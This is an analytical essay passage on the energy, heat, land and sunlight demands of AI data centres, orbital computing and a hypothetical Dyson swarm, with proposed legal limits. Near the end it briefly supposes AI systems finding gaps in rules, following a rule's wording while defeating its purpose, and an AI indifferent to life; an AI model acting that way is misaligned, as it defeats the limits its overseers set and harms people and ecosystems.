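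Projections for 2035 vary much more. In 2025 the IEA projected between about 700 TWh, if AI spread slowly and power was hard to get, and about 1,700 TWh, if AI spread fast and supply kept up. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* puts the top of the range at about 4.4 per cent of world electricity. In 2026 the agency lowered its fast case for the next few years because of physical limits on construction, as *The IEA Weighs in* notes, but it now sees a chance of higher demand after 2030.

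### Cheaper answers and harder tasks

Electricity use is growing because there are more chips, though chipmakers have partly offset this by getting more computing from each watt. *Our latest work*, a page of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections. If AI-focused centres needed 50 per cent more electricity for 2.6 times the capacity, the electricity used per unit of capacity fell by roughly 40 per cent. This is only an indication, because the electricity and capacity figures do not cover exactly the same period.

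Better software has cut costs much faster than better chips have. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, gives the average fall as 47 per cent every three months. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, about 750 times less.

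Estimates of how fast AI's costs are falling depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Prices also cover chips and profit, so they don't measure energy directly. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

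If energy per task fell tenfold while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity, they could have done about 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. But the mix of tasks changed. Major AI companies reported about three times as many active users as a year earlier, and many of those users had moved to heavier tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Using AI to answer every ordinary internet search in the world with text would take less than 4 TWh a year.

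As computing has become more efficient and cheaper, people have so far increased their use of it faster than efficiency has improved, so total electricity use has risen. Jevons described the same rebound for coal. That could change if people ran out of valuable tasks for AI, but companies are now giving agents work that would have cost too much a year or two ago.

### How far chips are from the Landauer limit

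In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws 700 watts and performs up to about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, each calculation uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. But each calculation involves many steps inside the chip. If those steps erased about 2,400 bits in total, the energy used per bit would be 100,000 times the minimum, the figure that Zhu and Zhu give for today's logic operations.

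Silicon chips will probably never close most of that gap, because they must charge and discharge the wires between transistors and need enough voltage to tell a 0 from a 1 reliably. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those in use at the time. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, that gain would offset less than six years of growth, and even a 100,000-fold gain would offset only about 12 years.

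Heat could stop engineers from packing chips more tightly before the chips reach Landauer's limit. A reader of the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) cites a 2003 calculation that switches packed as densely as physics allows would release 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre. The Sun's surface emits about 6,000 watts from the same area. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use less energy. Engineers have built small reversible circuits but nothing that competes with ordinary chips.

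### Turbines, memory and money

A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but the power lines and power stations to supply it often take longer. The IEA reports that orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025 and that the fast memory that AI chips need will probably be scarce until at least the end of 2027. Kauf also lists transformers, grid connections and the assembly of finished chips as bottlenecks.

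Money has been easier to find. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 per cent in 2026, to over $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. At that price, $700 billion would buy about 18 gigawatts of data centres, equal to a third of the average power that the world's data centres use now.

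The IEA's projection for 2030 implies an average increase of only about 11 gigawatts a year. The two figures are compatible because data centres seldom run at full power and some of the money replaces old computers or is spent on other things. But the companies can no longer pay for all of this spending themselves, so growth now depends on whether lenders and investors keep expecting AI to be profitable.

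Lists of proposed data centres are a poor guide to future demand because most of the projects are unlikely to open at their proposed size. In the United Kingdom, developers have proposed 140 data centres that could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to IET. Running constantly at that power, they would use 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

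### Would data centres match all other electricity use by 2050?

Nachtrieb and Smith project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They start from data centres' 1.5 per cent share in 2024 and extend their recent growth. If data centres' electricity use grows by a fraction a each year and all other use by a fraction b, the time until they are equal is:

years = ln(other use ÷ data-centre use) ÷ [ln(1 + a) − ln(1 + b)]

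Other uses of electricity consumed about 31,300 TWh in 2025, 65 times as much as data centres. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the IEA expects total electricity use to nearly double by 2050. That is growth of about 2.7 per cent a year.

| Yearly growth of data centres' use | Year of parity if other use stays constant | Year of parity if other use grows by 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
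| 5% | 2110 | 2213 |
| 10% | 2069 | 2086 |
| 12.7%, the average since 2015 | 2060 | 2070 |
| 15%, the recent average | 2055 | 2062 |
| 17%, the rate in 2025 | 2052 | 2057 |
| 25% | 2044 | 2046 |

The date of 2050 is too early even under Nachtrieb and Smith's own assumptions. Their formula gives 2056 if data centres' electricity use grows by 15 per cent a year and all other use grows by the 2 per cent they assume. Changing the growth rate by a few percentage points moves the date by decades, and nobody can predict growth that precisely for that long. If use by AI-focused centres alone kept growing by 50 per cent a year, as it did in 2025, it would match all other use by about 2039. But the IEA projects that this rate will halve, to an average of 25 per cent a year until 2030.

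The size of the industry at parity is a better test of the projection than the date. In the case that gives 2062, data centres would use about 9.5 TW, half of humanity's present energy use, and would need film the size of the United Kingdom. In the last year before parity they would add 1.2 TW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $47 trillion, about two-fifths of the world's present yearly output. Even if the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year until then, this spending would be about 13 per cent of output, compared with well under 1 per cent today. People would spend that much only if AI did a large part of all paid work.

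*The Kelvin Limit* points out that counting only the power data centres draw leaves out the energy used to make the new chips and buildings that fast growth requires. Including it would bring parity forward somewhat. In the other direction, the same reader's comment gives hard disks as an example of a steady trend in computing that broke. The amount of data that fit on a given area of disk grew by about 39 per cent a year in the 2000s, but by less than 8 per cent a year from 2009 to 2018.

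### An earlier parity forecast that failed

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8 per cent of American electricity, and that computers and the internet would use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the assumptions and found that the 8 per cent figure was about eight times too high. By 2010 data centres used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity.

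Efficiency gains then kept data centres' electricity use almost flat. Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the work done in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6 per cent. The gains came as operators moved work from half-idle company servers to large, busy data centres that wasted less power on cooling.

Those savings were partly one-off. Older data centres often used as much electricity for cooling and other support as for computing. The best large ones now use only about a tenth as much for support as for computing, so little is left to save there. Growth resumed when companies began to fill data centres with AI chips, so anyone who had extended the flat trend of the 2010s would have been wrong too. Huber and Mills's failed forecast is a good reason to distrust a parity date, but it doesn't show that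 data centres' electricity use will level off again.

### Gas, water, land and copper

Data centres are already affecting their surroundings, mostly through the power plants that supply them. American developers who face long waits for grid connections have planned about 47 gigawatts of gas power on their own sites, according to Kauf. The IEA found from satellite images that developers had begun clearing land or building for only about a fifth of these projects. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. Such sites need 30 to 70 per cent more generating equipment than their demand alone would require, because AI computers' demand can swing by half within a second and the supply must not fail.

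In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran its Colossus data centre partly on gas turbines it brought to the site. An environmental law group counted 35 in 2025, and the county later permitted 15. Using satellite data, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which damages lungs and plants, had risen by 79 per cent close to the site. A few bad days affect peaks much more than averages, and the area has other large polluters, so xAI may not have caused the whole increase.

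Data centres produce a small share of the world's carbon emissions, but their emissions will rise by 70 per cent by 2030, mainly from gas and coal power, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese article on the *World Energy Outlook*. In April, the IEA projected that they would be about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, around 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity supply.

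Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, enough to irrigate very roughly 130 square kilometres of crops. The power stations that supplied them consumed about 12 times as much. According to Google's 2025 environmental report, a single data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 3.8 billion litres in 2024. Consuming that much water does little harm beside a large river like the Missouri but could drain a small stream or a desert aquifer.

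Data centre buildings take up little land. Meta's planned two-gigawatt Hyperion site in Louisiana occupies about 9 square kilometres of former farmland. Solar parks like today's would need about 200 square kilometres to supply it, but in 2025 state regulators approved three gas power plants instead. Kauf reports that all but two of the 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Data centres could move to empty deserts more easily than most industries, but their owners have so far preferred to stay near cities.

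Mining is harder to trace to particular data centres. A Microsoft data centre in Chicago contains about 27 tonnes of copper for each megawatt, according to the copper industry. At that rate, the growth in data centres that the IEA projects by 2030 would take at least 1.4 million tonnes of copper, about 1 per cent of what miners will produce over the same five years. Miners would have to move nearly 300 million tonnes of rock to get it.

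### From data centres to other machines

The largest AI data centres have grown faster than Binder's automated economy would. The IEA tracks 93 of them by satellite, and 金融界 reports that their capacity rose tenfold in two years, doubling every seven months. They could grow this fast because they started small and bought their equipment from an economy hundreds of times larger. A self-expanding machine economy would have to make all its own turbines, transformers and copper.

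Data centres are now short of those things, which supports Binder's finding that electricity takes longest to expand. But people still design, build and approve nearly all of this equipment. The 15 per cent growth of data centres therefore reflects how quickly today's workers and factories respond to a sudden rise in demand, and automated factories might respond much faster. Factories could not match computing's gains in efficiency, though.

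AI could also change energy use more through the rest of the economy than through data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. That is roughly 0.2 to 0.8 TW, compared with 0.19 TW for data centres at the top of the IEA's range. Known uses of AI could save about 0.4 TW by then if companies adopted them widely. The IEA assumes that AI mostly raises output in office work in rich countries, where growth takes little extra energy. If AI instead ran robots that built mines, steelworks and more robots, most of the new demand would come from those industries, and data-centre statistics would not include it.

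## Whether industry would move to space, and what that would do to Earth's sunlight

Computing could be the first large industry to leave Earth, since a data centre mainly needs electricity and can send its results back by radio or laser. Some people hope that the rest of a machine economy would follow before it displaced life on Earth. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth intercepts, and space has no ecosystems to shade. Owners would also have more reason to leave as heat and scarce land made Earth a worse place to build.

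The usual reply is that owners would use the nearest resources first, because ore, factories and customers are all on Earth and a sunny desert is much easier to reach than orbit. Whether Earth would come first depends on the cost of launching enough equipment to supply a kilowatt, and on how soon machines can build more machines from lunar rock or asteroids.

### The price of a kilowatt in orbit

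Putting a kilogram into orbit 650 kilometres up takes at least 34 megajoules (MJ). Rockets use far more because they also have to lift their own fuel. Starship, which SpaceX is developing, burns very roughly 5 to 10 kilograms of methane for each kilogram it delivers, or 250 to 500 MJ. According to Ex Terra JSC's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build Space-Based AI Data Centers*, SpaceX expects its satellites to provide 100 watts of computing power per kilogram. At that rate, they would take one to two months to supply as much energy as their launch used. Binder's film system on the ground would take about ten days to supply as much energy as went into it in total.

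Launch prices are a bigger obstacle. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) set out Google's plan for orbital computing, Project Suncatcher, in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They calculate that at $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like SpaceX's current Starlink models would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of solar power. Over a five-year life, this implies a satellite mass of about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. The table applies that ratio to other launch prices.

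| Launch price per kilogram | Basis | Launch cost per kilowatt per year | Equivalent price of electricity per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | Falcon 9, roughly | $10,900 | $1,250 |
| $200 | Google's projection for about 2035 | $810 | $92 |
| $60 | Starship's cost if parts fly 10 times | $240 | $28 |
| $15 | Starship's cost if parts fly 100 times | $60 | $7 |

American data centres now pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity, so launch costs would be comparable with their power bills at $200 per kilogram. To reach that price by 2035, SpaceX would need about 180 Starship launches a year, and its prices would have to keep falling by 20 per cent each time the total mass it has launched doubles.

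A machine economy would make this comparison less favourable to space. Automated factories that built cheap rockets would also build cheap solar panels for the desert. Even at $15 per kilogram, launching the equipment would cost the equivalent of $7 per megawatt-hour, not counting the satellite itself. However, panels in the best orbits receive up to eight times as much sunlight in a year as panels on the ground at middle latitudes, and they need almost no batteries.

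Satellites also need radiators to shed their heat. A satellite using 150 kilowatts would need about 125 square metres of radiators at 57 °C and 440 square metres of solar panels. The radiators and their pipes still add mass. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to save mass by combining solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels.

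Moving industry to low orbit would do little to reduce the heat it adds to Earth. A panel facing the Sun 650 kilometres up sends about a quarter of its heat down to the planet. Generating 1 TW at 25 per cent efficiency takes 4 TW of sunlight, most of which would otherwise miss Earth, so the planet would gain about 1 TW of heat. Generating the same power with dark film on bright desert sand adds 1.25 TW. Low orbits also have limited room. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the orbits with nearly constant sunlight to hold terawatts of computing, whereas film on the world's deserts could supply 800 TW.

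### Orbital computing in late 2026

Companies have so far flown only small prototypes of orbital data centers. Starcloud, an American start-up, put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. In October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips (Maxwell 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*).

Google had already tested such chips on the ground by firing protons at them. The chips' memory began to show irregularities at nearly three times the radiation dose that Google expects over five years in orbit. Stray particles would also corrupt about one answer in three million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this error rate acceptable for running AI models but do not yet know whether it is acceptable for training them. Their design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of a central point and exchanging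 data by laser. In the laboratory, the researchers sent 800 gigabits a second each way over a short distance.

SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million satellites. The company described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to a public notice from the FCC (2026), the American satellite communications regulator. A Kardashev II civilization uses all the power of its star. In June SpaceX presented AI1, a satellite with a 70-metre wingspan, 150 kilowatts of computing power and a liquid-cooled radiator (The News International, *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers*, 2026).

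The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, in November. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX must start deployment by November 2033, launch a tenth of the satellites by 2035 and half by November 2038. The company hopes to move faster, and *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) gives 2027 as a possible start for computing in orbit. A million satellites like AI1 would use 0.15 TW, nearly three times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025 but less than 1 per cent of humanity's energy use.

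In the filing for its stock-market listing, SpaceX warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is only weak evidence that the plan will fail. SpaceWar's *The S-1* (2026) argues that the filing refutes the case for investing in SpaceX, which it describes as a satellite internet business with a loss-making AI division.

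The most practical criticism concerns repairs. The Next Web points out that new AI chips appear every two to three years, and that replacing one in orbit takes a launch or a robotic servicing mission. Starcloud's cost estimate also looks optimistic. In a 2024 white paper, the company put the ten-year cost of a 40-megawatt data centre, excluding chips, at $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on the ground. It budgeted $5 million for a single launch at about $30 per kilogram, which implies roughly 4 kilograms per kilowatt, a fifth of the mass in Google's calculation.

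Electricity is a small part of AI companies' costs, though. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt, or $38,000 per kilowatt, mostly for chips. Launching the equipment for each kilowatt at $200 per kilogram would add about $4,000. A company facing a wait of several years for a grid connection might accept that extra cost, even with cheap desert land available. Delays and local opposition could therefore push computing into space well before heat or a shortage of land did.

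### What frequent launches would do to the air

Universe Today reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has written of launching 200 tonnes every hour. That would be about 1.75 million tonnes a year, compared with about 2,200 tonnes that SpaceX launched in 2025. The rockets would burn at least 10 million tonnes of methane a year, producing less than 0.1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

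Rockets also release soot and water vapour in the stratosphere, where no rain washes them out. In 2022, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modelled kerosene-fuelled rockets emitting 10,000 tonnes of soot a year, and found that parts of the stratosphere warmed by 0.5 to 2 °C and the ozone layer thinned. Methane probably makes less soot than kerosene, but researchers have few measurements from large methane engines in flight.

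Old satellites burn up as they fall back to Earth. If Starmind's satellites weighed 1.5 tonnes each and lasted five years, 200,000 would re-enter every year, a total of 300,000 tonnes. That is very roughly 20 times the mass of meteoric dust and rock that reaches the atmosphere each year. Satellites also contain far more aluminium than meteors do, and aluminium oxide can speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues found aluminium and other metals from spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach plants and plankton, so moving industry to low orbit could harm living things without taking any of their land.

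Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. If 1 per cent of Starmind's satellites failed, there would be 10,000 dead ones, nearly as many as all the satellites SpaceX has in orbit today.

### Building from lunar rock

Industry could avoid most of these launches by making its equipment in space. Fortune (2026) describes SpaceX's plan to extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and build satellites on the Moon. Chips and some other materials would still come from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher would throw the satellites into space. Leaving the Moon takes 2.8 MJ per kilogram, a twelfth of the minimum for reaching low Earth orbit.

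Musk suggests that the Moon could supply 500 to 1,000 TW of AI satellites a year. At 100 watts per kilogram, that is 5 to 10 billion tonnes of satellites a year, several times the world's annual steel output. Launching 5 billion tonnes a year would take less than half a terawatt. Building the satellites would be harder, since nobody has yet refined even one tonne of metal on the Moon.

Until factories in space can expand themselves, the amount that rockets can launch from Earth would limit how fast industry there could grow. Terafab, a joint project of Musk's companies, has a target of launching 10 million tonnes a year, enough for satellites with a total power of about 1 TW. A machine economy on Earth that doubled its energy use from 19 TW to 38 TW in a year would add about 19 times as much.

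The late start matters even if industry grows as fast in space as on Earth. Suppose both double every year. Industry on Earth, starting from 19 TW, would reach 510 TW, the planetary boundary for radiative forcing, in under five years. Industry on the Moon, starting from 0.15 TW, as much as a complete Starmind, would take nearly 12 years to reach the same power. To catch up by the time Earth reaches the boundary, lunar industry would need a doubling time of under five months. Space could therefore relieve Earth in time only if industry grew more slowly on Earth, started very early in space, or grew much faster there.

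### Taking Mercury apart

In the longer run, industry could collect much more sunlight from orbits around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how to build a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury. They call this exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites their work as a striking example of the method.

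The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, where sunlight is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power throws material into space at 9 MJ per kilogram. Machines take five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit. Half of it is suitable, and each square metre of collector weighs 3.92 kilograms. The first five-year cycle therefore gives:

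power: 9,090 W/m² × 1 km² × 1/3 = 3.0 GW

material launched: 3.0 GW × 1/10 ÷ 9 MJ/kg = 34 kg per second

new collectors: 34 kg/s × 5 years × 1/2 ÷ 3.92 kg/m² = 680 km²

The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the next cycle can launch far more material. If each cycle multiplied the collector area by 680, just under six cycles would be enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation uses up the planet in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. A stricter calculation with the same inputs, in which every kilogram takes a full five years to start collecting light, gives about 41 years. Growth is exponential in both cases, and most of the construction happens at the end.

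Heat would probably prevent either schedule. The Quantum Milkman criticises this part of the scheme in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Lifting most of Mercury in four years, with nine times the lifting energy going into processing and losses, would release nearly a billion watts per square metre of its surface. The surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate that away. Even if the machines released 99 per cent of the heat somewhere else, the ground would reach about 3,300 °C and melt.

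Lighter collectors would help a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. The film alone would need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. But if Mercury's surface had to stay below 700 °C and nine-tenths of the energy became heat there, lifting even that much would take a few centuries. The asteroid belt also has enough material for the film, spread over many small bodies that could lose heat more easily. A swarm is possible on these figures, but 31 years is closer to a lower limit than a forecast.

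### How much warning Earth would get

If the collectors were spread evenly around the Sun inside Earth's orbit, with no gap for Earth, the planet would lose the same share of sunlight as the swarm collected. In the stricter version of the Mercury calculation, the collector area doubles about every eight months towards the end.

| Years before completion | Sunlight lost at Earth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% |
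| 7 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0 | 100% |

The Sun's brightness varies by about 0.1 per cent over its 11-year cycle, so the dimming would not stand out until about seven years before the end. It would barely affect plants for another three or four years. By the time Earth had lost 5 per cent of its light, the swarm would be producing hundreds of billions of times as much power as humanity uses now, and people on Earth would have little hope of stopping its owners by force.

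Astronomers could see the mining on Mercury long before the swarm dimmed Earth's sunlight, and people would have to respond to the construction rather than wait for the dimming. They would have more time if heat limited the mining, because the swarm would then grow steadily over centuries instead of doubling repeatedly until it was finished.

### How large a gap Earth needs

If the Sun were a point, the swarm could spare Earth's sunlight by giving up very little of its area. The light would reach Earth in a narrow cone, and the swarm would need a gap only where that cone passed through it. The gap would follow Earth around the Sun and take up about 5 parts in ten billion of the swarm's area, the share Yudkowsky calculated. Alternatively, the builders could leave a permanently empty band around the Sun in the plane of Earth's orbit. The band's share of the area would be Earth's radius divided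 by Earth's distance from the Sun, or about 4 parts in 100,000.

The real Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so light from its edges passes well outside that narrow cone. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 times Earth's. To let light from the whole Sun reach the whole Earth, a gap there would need a radius of:

696,000 km × (1 − 0.387) + 6,371 km × 0.387 = 429,000 km

This is more than 170 times the radius for a point-like Sun.

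| Way of sparing Earth | Area lost if the Sun were a point | Area lost with the real Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows Earth | 5 parts in ten billion | 14 parts in a million |
| Permanently empty band | 4 parts in 100,000 | 0.7 per cent |

The smaller gap would be useless, because an observer on Earth would see only about a thirty-thousandth of the Sun through it. The observer would see less than 1 per cent of the Sun through the smaller band.

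The larger gap would still let through only a small share of the Sun's output. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's fortune, it would be equivalent to about $2.3 million instead of $77. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth, bringing the loss back towards 5 parts in ten billion. An AI indifferent to life might be unwilling to give up even that much energy.

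A permanent band has a worse problem, because every ordinary orbit around the Sun passes through it. Each orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so it either stays in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice on each trip. Collectors could stay out of the band only by hovering on the pressure of sunlight, and for that they would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, even with perfect mirrors. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh over 2,500 times as much, and the thin film weighs about five times as much.

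Orbiting collectors could open a moving gap more easily. A collector in a steeply tilted orbit at Mercury's distance would cross the sunlight headed for Earth about once every 50 years, for up to five hours. It could turn edge-on to the Sun for those hours, blocking almost no light, without changing its orbit.

### Why a gap would not be enough

A swarm has to give off nearly all the power it absorbs as heat. If a complete swarm radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight, so it would be dark but not necessarily frozen. If the swarm had a gap that let sunlight through to Earth, the planet would receive both the sunlight and the infrared, and the oceans would boil.

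The swarm's heat would become a problem for Earth long before the swarm was complete. Earth intercepts 173,000 TW of sunlight, so a swarm that collected 0.3 per cent of the Sun's output would send Earth about 510 TW of heat, enough to reach the boundary for radiative forcing. At 7 per cent, the heat would pass 12,000 TW, a level at which some climate models produce a runaway greenhouse. Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not shade the planet, but a complete swarm there could still overheat it from all sides.

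Designers could direct most of the heat away from Earth. A flat radiator emits the least heat edge-on, so radiators parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would send most of their heat above and below it. The collectors would also need backs that gave off little infrared. This would take more work than leaving a gap for sunlight, because at any moment only about 14 collectors in a million would have to turn aside for the gap, while nearly all would need the special radiators.

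The gap would also need maintenance, because failed collectors would no longer turn aside. If 1 per cent of a complete swarm failed and stayed in orbit, Earth could lose up to 1 per cent of its sunlight. Collisions would make this worse by breaking collectors into fragments that nobody could steer. Project Dyson (2026), which is drawing up plans for a swarm, summarises calculations by the astronomer Brian Lacki that collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years. Arranging the collectors in well-separated rings could delay collisions within each ring for tens of thousands of years.

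An industry with a Dyson swarm would not physically need Earth's land or sunlight, because the rest of the Sun's light would supply billions of times as much energy. But it would leave Earth habitable only if its owners designed the whole swarm to do so and maintained it for as long as it existed.

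## Limits that would keep a share for living systems

Owners who cared nothing for living things might still leave room for them if the law required it and was enforced. Governments could limit the plant growth, land or sunlight that industry uses, the heat it releases, or its overall growth.

| Limit | What it restricts | How to measure it | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
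| Ceiling on HANPP | Plant growth taken or prevented | Satellite images, harvest records, vegetation models | National governments | Misses oceans and pollution, and barely counts deserts |
| Protected land and sea | Building and harvesting in mapped areas | Satellite images, visits | Governments, Indigenous peoples, treaty bodies | Protection exists only on paper |
| Cap on new heat | Reactors, fuel, beamed power, dark panels | Energy records, satellite data on reflectivity | Energy and nuclear regulators | Favours panels on dark, fertile ground |
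| Rule against dimming sunlight | Collectors and radiators in space | Tracking of orbits | Countries that license launches | Owners of a large swarm could ignore it |
| Taxes on land and heat | Profit from harmful sites and power sources | Land registers, meters | Tax authorities | Owners pay and keep expanding |
| Ownership or guardianship for ecosystems | Any use the guardians refuse | Title deeds, evidence in court | Courts | A government repeals the law |
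| Limit on reinvestment | Output that becomes new machines | Company accounts, counts of new plants | Governments | Owners relabel their investments |
| AI systems built to respect rules | Work that machines agree to do | Tests before and during use | Developers, outside evaluators | Systems find gaps, or owners retrain them |

### Protecting land and living matter

Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is already at least twice the planetary boundary of 10 per cent, so a law that capped it at that level would put every country in breach at once. A ban on further increases would be more practical. The law would also have to specify how HANPP is calculated, because if the estimate were revised down as it recently was, from 30 to 21 per cent, an unchanged ceiling would let industry take another 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

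Protected areas are easier to check, because a satellite image can show whether anyone has built there. But protecting 30 per cent of the land would barely limit an economy that doubled every year. Binder's thin solar film could still deliver about 4,100 TW from the other 70 per cent, so growth on land would end only six months sooner.

Legal guardians of a river or forest could refuse to let anyone build there, whatever price was offered. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one chosen by the government and one by the river's Māori people. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court used them to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. Such rights last only as long as courts and legislatures uphold them. In 2020 an American federal judge struck down the rights that voters in Toledo, Ohio, had given Lake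 Erie.

### Limiting heat, dimming and growth

Regulators would have to count new heat at its source, because a tenth of a watt per square metre from machines would be hard to distinguish from the 1.36 watts per square metre that, according to Zhu and Zhu, the planet is already gaining. Zhu and Zhu's proposal to credit AI with heat saved elsewhere would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can meter a data centre's heat but can only guess how much energy people would have used without the centre. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to claim large savings.

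A rule against dimming sunlight would need to cover the infrared that collectors give off as well as the light they block. It would also rule out blocking sunlight as a remedy for waste heat. Blocking 0.04 per cent of Earth's sunlight would offset about 51 TW of new heat, so owners might ask for an exemption. If they later wanted to offset 4,000 TW, they would have to block more than 3 per cent of the light that plants grow on.

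A tax on heat would have to be paired with a tax on land. Suppose a government charges $10 for each megawatt-hour of new heat. With the heat figures used earlier, the tax on a megawatt-hour of electricity would be $30 if it came from nuclear power, $12.50 from dark film on bright desert, and only $1 from film on forest. On its own, the heat tax would therefore reward developers for clearing forests. To cancel that reward, the yearly land tax would have to be about $40,000 higher on a hectare of forest than on a hectare of desert.

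A limit on reinvestment would slow every kind of expansion. If an economy could double every year by reinvesting everything, holding it to 2 per cent growth a year would mean putting only about 3 per cent of its output, after replacing worn-out equipment, into new capacity. Binder notes that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, so the rule would resemble present practice. But it would only postpone the end point, and officials would struggle to tell investment from consumption, since an army's robots, for example, could also build factories.

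Developers could also train the AI systems that ran industry to refuse work that broke a limit. This might be the only safeguard left if machines became too powerful for governments to control. It would fail if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers can't yet make an AI care about anything in particular. Even an obedient system might follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, for example by keeping HANPP constant while shading the sea. Owners under pressure from rivals could also retrain the system to ignore the limit.

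### A combined budget for land and heat

Suppose governments allowed solar film on 1 per cent of the land and capped new heat at 0.1 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* gives the film's output as 40 watts per square metre, so the two limits would allow:

solar: 1.47 million km² × 40 W/m² = 59 TW

nuclear or fusion: 510 million km² × 0.1 W/m² = 51 TW

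The total of 110 TW is 5.8 times humanity's present energy use, but it combines solar electricity with nuclear heat. If the reactors turned a third of their heat into electricity, they would supply 17 TW, bringing the total electricity supply to 76 TW.

This calculation leaves out the heat from the panels. On bright desert sand, each square metre of dark film adds about 50 watts of new heat, so film on 1 per cent of the land would add 74 TW and exceed the cap even with no reactors. On darker desert that reflects 25 per cent of the light, the same film would add 44 TW, leaving 7 TW under the cap for reactors.

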